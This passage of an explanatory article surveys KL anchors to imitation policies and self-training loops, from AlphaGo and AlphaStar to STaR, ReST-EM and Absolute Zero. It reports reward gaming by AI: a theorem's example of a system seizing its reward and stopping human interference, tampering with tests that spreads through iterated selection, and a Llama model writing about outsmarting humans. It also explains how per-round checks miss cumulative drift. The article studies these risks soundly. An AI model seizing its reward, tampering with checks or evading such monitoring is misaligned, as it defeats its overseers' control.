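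Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that the problem is worst in new situations. They study an idealized imitator that treats every possible computer program as a candidate model of the demonstrators. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of $2^{-n}$, so simple explanations count for more. The imitator adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the recorded actions, and averages the programs' predictions using those weights. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, a standard theoretical model of learning.

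Suppose all the records date from before 2031, and one program predicts them well. Another program makes the same predictions until 2031 and then does whatever earns the most reward. No amount of data from before 2031 can distinguish the two. The second program is longer, but only by the instructions for recognizing the new year and searching for rewarding actions. If these take Δ bits, its weight is $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.

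We can make the same change to every candidate, so when 2031 begins, the imitator assigns reward-seeking behavior a total weight of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. An optimizer can make that behavior certain with a one-time increase in KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats, or 13.9 nats if Δ is 20 bits.

The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes this. Whenever an event happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward from then on and whose total KL divergence from the imitator is limited. The limit depends on a constant and on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. It doesn't depend on how long the policy acts or how safely the demonstrators behaved.

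More data helps very little. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred takes more bits to describe. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous collections of data.

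The theorem matters for safety if getting nearly maximal reward requires doing something people would never do. The paper's example is a system that takes control of its own reward and stops people from interfering. An ordinary program that sums rewards is very short, so this kind of behavior is simple to describe even if hard to carry out.

They accept that the imitator in the theorem is unrealistic and that the systems they trained were too weak to test the theory directly. The theorem's constant may also be large in practice, because it includes the code for a planner and for updating beliefs. That code could well take hundreds of bits, in which case the theorem would allow a divergence of hundreds of nats, far more than the 10 or 20 in the experiment. The experiment also doesn't test whether highly rewarded behavior tends to be simple, because silence isn't simple as a result of earning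 a high reward. It does support the middle of the argument, by showing that after the initial divergence needed to switch an imitator to a simple pattern, an optimizer can continue the pattern with almost no further divergence.

A different measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Capping it at 1% would let a policy do something 1% of the time that people never do, even if the imitation policy copied them perfectly. A finite KL divergence from the imitation policy at least rules out anything to which that policy gives zero probability.

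### AlphaStar's anchor

The AI program AlphaStar shows that a penalty for departing from an imitation policy, which can fail to limit a system's conduct, need not limit its skill either. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), first trained an imitation policy on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. They improved it by reinforcement learning against a large group of other AI players, and penalized it throughout for its KL divergence from the imitation policy.

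| Policy | Rating on the official server | Ranked players it was rated above |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 (average of three races) | 84% |
| After reinforcement learning | 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 (one per race) | 99.8% |

All three final ratings are at Grandmaster level, the game's highest league. AlphaStar outplayed nearly everyone it had learned from, but not the very best players. Only one of the three versions was rated above 6,200, the minimum rating for the players in the second set of games.

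The penalty seems to have helped AlphaStar improve. In a simplified test, a version that began as the imitation policy but had no penalty reached a rating of 1,020, and adding the penalty raised this to 1,400. At those ratings, the version with the penalty should score about 90% against the one without it. A version trained without any human data reached only 149. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a player must take thousands of them before finding out who won. A program that hasn't yet learned to use aircraft also loses games when it builds them, so without guidance it stops building them before it learns to use them well. The penalty keeps such strategies in use long enough for the program to improve them.

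*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a theoretical version of this benefit. Its method clones an expert and then practices with a KL penalty for moving away from the clone. The practice needed to get within a given distance of the best possible score is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The penalty does little harm because a good clone is close to the expert, so the learner could play like the expert and incur almost no penalty. But the proof assumes that the expert is already nearly optimal, so it doesn't show that an anchored learner can far outperform its demonstrators, for which AlphaStar is better evidence.

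The KL penalty also didn't keep AlphaStar's style human. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) quotes the professional player Diego Schwimer, who called its strategies and style "entirely its own". Another professional, Dario Wünsch, thought its control of units was excellent but not beyond what a person could achieve. The program also had limits on how fast it could act, which, unlike the KL penalty, it could not exceed.

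### Moving the anchor

AlphaStar's anchor stayed fixed throughout training. Developers of reasoning models often update theirs, because a fixed one can stall progress. Huang, Jiang and colleagues explained in November 2026 how this can happen. They constructed a one-question problem where the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Best-of-20 would find that answer about 97% of the time. But REINFORCE, the basic method from which GRPO derives, first drives the best answer's probability almost to zero, even though the average reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target score gets closer to the best possible.

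An update can make the best answer less likely even as it raises the average reward. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 10%, a nearly-as-good answer earns 0.9 and has 80%, and a worthless answer earns 0 and has the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.82. An update with a step size of 1 raises the logarithm of each answer's weight by the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 for the second-best, which gains more only because it is more common. After one update, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1, the best answer's probability falls from 10% to 9.7%, while the average reward rises to 0.83.

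A fixed anchor doesn't solve the problem. A strong one keeps the model too close to the base model to improve much, and one weak enough to allow a nearly perfect score is too weak to stop the collapse in time.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that developers can avoid this by using a strong penalty and regularly replacing the reference with the latest version of the model. If training solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

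$$\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

Twenty rounds with λ = 1 lead to the same policy as one round with λ = 0.05. Each round is easy because the model has to change only a little, but the changes add up. The full guarantees apply only to simplified models that reweight fixed features, and they treat each answer as a single unit. Still, switching to a new reference had already restarted stalled progress in longer training runs.

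By the same arithmetic, repeated rounds loosen any bound on the policy's behavior. Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 to an act that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the imitation policy, and 0 to everything else. With λ = 1 and exact training, the act's probability is 1 in 45,000 after 10 rounds, 33% after 20 and 99.99% after 30. No single round moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, so someone who checked only the divergence from the latest reference would never see a large change.

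In practice, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance would probably never occur during training, so it would never be rewarded, unless training on other tasks first made it more likely.

According to Huang, Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek's training and the methods behind the Kimi models reset the reference policy. Other published recipes, including the one for the open model Olmo, use no KL penalty. In either case, training starts from the original imitation policy, but nothing in the method keeps the final model within a fixed distance of it.

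### Stricter anchors and their costs

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but measuring it from a different policy, the cautious imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrators assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 20%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and any policy that sometimes takes the action has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

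As long as the true model of the demonstrators is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrators. This removes the problem in Theorem 1, where an optimizer could amplify behavior just because the imitator could not rule it out.

With the repair, limiting the system's divergence from the imitation policy works as well as limiting its divergence from the demonstrators themselves, but no better. A cap on KL divergence completely rules out only what the demonstrators never do. If they do something once in a million times, a cap of 5.9 nats still lets the system do it 48% of the time.

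It also requires people to stay available, because the system should ask for help when the plausible models' predictions differ. How often this happens depends on a setting α. The imitator keeps a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely. For a 99% chance of never dropping a true model with a starting weight of one in a million, α must be below 10⁻⁸. An α this low also keeps many wrong models, so the system has to ask for help more often.

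Requests for help become rare over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite number. A probability that falls as $t^{-0.4}$ would satisfy this, but the system would still ask about once every 250 steps after a million steps.

The largest drawback is that nobody knows how to build this imitator for realistic systems. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible ones. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same possibility. They also concede that any constraint strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior might limit how far a system can surpass people.

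*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the ordinary imitation policy but changes the penalty, so that it compares the situations two policies encounter and the actions they take over time, instead of only their choices in each situation. This matters when a small change in action has large consequences. In one of the paper's tests, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the proxy reward is the average speed of traffic. A car that brakes for a moment longer at an on-ramp has barely changed its actions, but it may leave a long queue behind it.

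They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1$$

Raising one event's probability from one in a billion to 1% takes hardly more KL divergence than raising another's from 1% to 10%. The chi-squared divergence is 100,000 for the first change and 0.8 for the second. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a chi-squared divergence of at most about 499. A cap at that level lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to at most 2.2%, compared with 48% under a KL cap based on best-of-1,000.

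Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, if the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 in the situations that the original policy encounters. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, the guarantee can take the form

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

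With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4. A higher correlation allows a weaker penalty.

In tests on traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and a language model, penalties on visited situations led to a higher true reward than penalties on actions alone. The chi-squared version often scored higher than the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty on visited situations is still not enough by itself, because the results on heavy-tailed errors apply to it too.

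To estimate this penalty, developers must train another network to distinguish the situations the new policy reaches from those the original reaches. This network has the least data where an accurate estimate matters most. If the original policy reaches some situation once in a billion steps, a million recorded steps will almost certainly contain no example of it, and the network's estimate of whether the new policy has made it a thousand or a million times more common will be a guess.

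## Training on the system's own output, from Go to language models

A system that can improve on its own choices can train on the better choices. It learns to imitate this stronger version of itself, improves on the result, and repeats the process. DeepMind's programs for the board game Go are the best-known example. The first began by imitating human players, and a later one learned without using any human games.

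### AlphaGo's human start

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the full-sized game without a handicap. Its imitation policy learned from 160,000 games played by high-ranked players (6 to 9 dan) on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human move in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

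The policy still played worse than the people it imitated. Without search, it had a rating of 1517 on the paper's scale. A program ranked 2 dan on KGS had a rating of 1298, and one ranked 6 dan had 1888, so the 6 dan program should win about 89% of games against the policy. The strongest version of Maia also played chess worse than the people it imitated.

The researchers then trained a copy of the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in a day, and afterwards won more than 80% of games against the imitation policy. They also trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. When the network was trained on the KGS games, it memorized their results, and its error was twice as high on new positions as on familiar ones. Training it on 30 million positions,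 each from a different self-play game, solved this problem.

AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which Allie also uses in chess. It evaluated positions using both the value network and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 1517 |
| With search and the value network | 2177 |
| With search and rollouts | 2416 |
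| With search, the value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| The same, on many computers | 3140 |

In all these versions, the imitation policy proposed moves for the search. The policy improved by self-play played better on its own but was worse at proposing moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

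AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. If AlphaGo would always play that move in that position, its density ratio for that decision is 10,000.

People sometimes play moves this improbable. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won, had the same estimated chance. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, so if 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, people will play one of the 200 about 2% of the time. Move 37 was remarkable because AlphaGo found, among the many unlikely moves, one that was good.

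### Search as the demonstrator

Search made AlphaGo stronger, but the published version did not train its policy to imitate the moves that search chose. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method that does, called expert iteration. It has four steps:

1. A fast network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
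2. A slower tree search, the expert, works out a better choice in each position.
3. Training produces a new apprentice that imitates the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search, and the cycle starts again.

They tested the method on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The first expert was a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. A network trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. A search guided by this network won 97% of games against the plain search. By comparison, doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. The final program, which started with no knowledge of good play, defeated a former computer Hex champion.

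Within each round, imitation still limits the apprentice to the expert's level, but the next expert is stronger, so the limit rises. Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between apprentice and expert limits how much the apprentice can improve in each round. Progress therefore stops when search can no longer find better moves than the apprentice does, or when the apprentice can no longer learn the moves that search finds.

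*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy. Expert iteration improves the policy by looking several moves ahead instead of one.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used the same idea in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero. It knew the rules but began with random play. A single network gave each move a a probability p(a) and estimated the game's result as v. Before each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations, and the share of them that went to each move became the target π(a). When the game ended, the result z was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimized

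$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

plus a small penalty that discourages memorization. The second term is the loss from behavioral cloning, with the search as the demonstrator.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search spends 40% of its simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 40%. The next search starts from that higher probability and may spend 80% of its simulations on the move. The researchers mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search to keep it from missing good moves that the network had rated as unlikely. They also let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the previous best one.

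After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning method as Zero but started from human games. It also used rollouts and hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games.

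The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games, to compare how well each network predicted professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero was worse than a program trained on human games at predicting professionals' moves, but better at predicting who would win. It became the stronger player within the first day of training. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's larger network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search. Better network design accounts for part of that improvement.

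AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as professionals about half the time, although it was not trained on any of their games. During training it rediscovered standard sequences that people play in the corners, then came to favor variations that nobody had known. Strong players can evidently play alike just because the same moves are good, so a program that usually plays like people need not have learned anything from them.

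### A language model's own correct solutions

Language models can use a simpler version of the loop. A model writes solutions to many problems, a verifier identifies the correct ones, and the model trains on those. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They showed it about ten worked examples, had it write reasoning and an answer for each training problem, and kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. They then trained the original model on the reasoning they had kept and used the new model to write the next set of solutions.

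The model learns nothing from problems it fails to solve, so the loop stalls once it stops solving new ones. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues told the model the correct answer to each failed problem and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint before training the model on the reasoning.

| Test | Worked examples only | Trained on answers without reasoning | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
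| Common-sense questions | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| School mathematics problems | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

STaR did not outperform people, who score 89% on the common-sense questions. The loop's progress is clearer in an experiment with addition, where the model at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right. Without hints, it generally learned longer sums only after it could do shorter ones.

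The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps some bad reasoning. Suppose a model answers 100 five-option questions, reasoning correctly on 40 and guessing on the other 60. It will guess about 12 correctly, so about 12 of the 52 solutions it trains on will contain bad reasoning.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family and a method called ReST-EM. For each problem, they sampled 32 solutions in competition mathematics or 64 in programming, and kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems would not dominate. In each round they trained the original model on the kept solutions. The ideal result of a round is the policy

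$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; r(x,y)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$$

where r is 1 for a correct solution y to problem x and 0 for a wrong one. The table works through one round with invented success rates.

| Problem | Success rate | Correct solutions expected in 32 samples | Available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 16 | 10 |
| B | 2% | 0.6 | at least one, with a 48% chance |
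| C | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | almost certainly none |

If training on A and B teaches the model a technique that raises its success rate on C to 5%, the next 32 samples have an 81% chance of including a correct solution to C. Later rounds depend on this kind of generalization. If the model only learned to reproduce the kept solutions exactly, it would always solve A after one round, and another round would not change its results on A.

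ReST-EM raised test accuracy by about six percentage points in both mathematics and programming. In mathematics, the largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. In programming, a second round lowered test accuracy even though the model kept improving on its training problems. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small set of 2,342 training problems.

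Training the model on its own solutions also worked better than training it on solutions written by people, even when both sets covered the same 5,000 or so mathematics problems with one solution to each. This may be because a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

### Loops that write their own problems

Developers of reasoning models combine this loop with reinforcement learning. To make its R1 model, DeepSeek sampled solutions from a model it had already trained by reinforcement learning and kept about 600,000 good ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, trained its base model on the whole set and then applied more reinforcement learning. It also used the set to train smaller models.

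ReST-EM still needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out a missing part from the others. Running the program shows whether the puzzle is valid and the answer correct, so nobody has to supply problems or answers.

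The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if no attempt does. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one it always or never solves gets none. This favors puzzles the model can solve but usually doesn't. The loop raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's average score on programming and mathematics tests by about ten percentage points. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, because the starting model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

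The verifier checked the model's answers but not its written reasoning. When the researchers started from a Llama model instead, it once wrote about wanting to outsmart less intelligent humans. One such passage is weak evidence of how the model would act, but it shows that a training loop can improve problem-solving without anyone selecting for acceptable reasoning.

### Loops with no upward pressure

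Repeated training on a model's own output does not always aim at something better than human data. Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced a method called SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). In each round, the model answers questions that people have also answered. Training makes the human answers more probable relative to the model's own. With exact training, the new policy is

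$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where λ controls the size of each step. Once the model matches the human data, the fraction is 1 for every answer and nothing changes.

If the driver turns left 80% of the time and a model starts at 50%, then with λ = 2 the model turns left 67% of the time after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three, approaching 80%. A model that started at 95% would move down towards 80%, even if left were always correct. SPIN raised one model's average score on a set of standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2, probably because ordinary training had not fully captured the human data. Its developers acknowledge that the fixed human target limits how well the model can perform.

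Training on unfiltered output can make a model worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. Later generations produced more errors and repetition. In one example, a prompt about medieval architecture eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

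Rare features disappear first. If 1% of a model's outputs have some feature and the next model learns from 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 has it. A model that matched that sample exactly would never produce the feature. In other runs the feature becomes more common by chance, so its average frequency across runs stays at 1%. Unlike selection, this process does not favor better outputs.

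Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage depends on discarding the earlier data. They analyzed a simple statistical model in which each generation adds the same amount of data. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If developers keep the human data and add each generation's output to it, the error grows at most in proportion to

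$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

In the linear regression analysis in "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?", keeping the old data alongside each generation's output limits the error after ten generations to 1.55 times that of the first, instead of 10 times, and it never exceeds 1.65 times. Keeping the old data also prevented collapse in the paper's experiments with language and image models. Accidental collapse is therefore less likely when developers archive their data, but archiving only preserves quality. To improve on the data, the training loop needs a way to prefer better outputs, such as a verifier or search.

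### Ten rounds of choosing the best of four

Selection can also make unwanted behavior more common, and the effect multiplies over rounds. Choosing the best of four samples makes any output at most four times as likely. If the model then learns to produce the selected outputs directly, the next round can make them up to four times as likely again. After $t$ rounds, an output can be up to $4^t$ times as likely as under the starting policy.

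If the model learns to copy the selected outputs exactly and the scorer stays the same, $t$ rounds of training on the best of four samples give the same policy as choosing the best of $4^t$ samples from the original model. The best of four outputs, each of which is already the best of four, is the best of 16. Ten rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,048,576 samples, but require only 40 samples per training example.

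| Rounds | Largest density ratio | Highest probability of a behavior that began at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 250 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 950 |
| 15 | 1.1 billion | 66% |

The last column assumes that the behavior appears in the samples, which is unlikely at first, and that the scorer always prefers it. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor would miss the total change, as with a regularly updated KL reference.

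STaR and ReST-EM restart training from the original model in each round. Singh and colleagues did this to limit drift, and it helped on a programming test that the model had not trained for. Restarting doesn't restore the original bound, because the latest model generates the training data. If training fits those data closely, the trained model will resemble the latest model's selected outputs, whichever weights it started from.

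A verifier that only accepts or rejects can shift behavior even faster. Suppose a model never solves a certain programming problem honestly, but one attempt in a million passes the tests by tampering with them. If the model copied the accepted attempts exactly, it would tamper every time after one round, making tampering a million times as likely (a density ratio of a million). The cheat probably wouldn't appear in 32 samples for the problem. But a run with 7,500 such problems, at 32 samples each, draws 240,000 samples and has a 21% chance of producing at least one successful cheat, which the model might learn to use on other problems.

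### What can remain of the people

The starting policy can have a lasting influence on features that the verifier doesn't score. If 70% of a model's correct proofs use algebra and 30% use geometry, a filter that accepts both equally preserves that ratio. The same applies to tone, vocabulary and the order of steps in a solution. These habits survive only because nothing selects against them, and they can drift by chance over many rounds.

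When Zelikman and colleagues stopped showing the model the original worked examples, its reasoning gradually drifted away from them. Showing the examples in every round kept the style more consistent, but may also have kept the model closer to the examples' quality and difficulty. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a similar case.

The starting policy also affects which problems a system can solve first, and so what it can learn from. GPT-2 was too weak for STaR to work even on addition. AlphaStar did badly when it started without human data. AlphaGo Zero succeeded from random play because every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play terribly. Concepts from human text may likewise determine which proofs a language model tries first. If its training problems never require different concepts, it may keep the human ones indefinitely, including misconceptions that don't lead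 to wrong answers.
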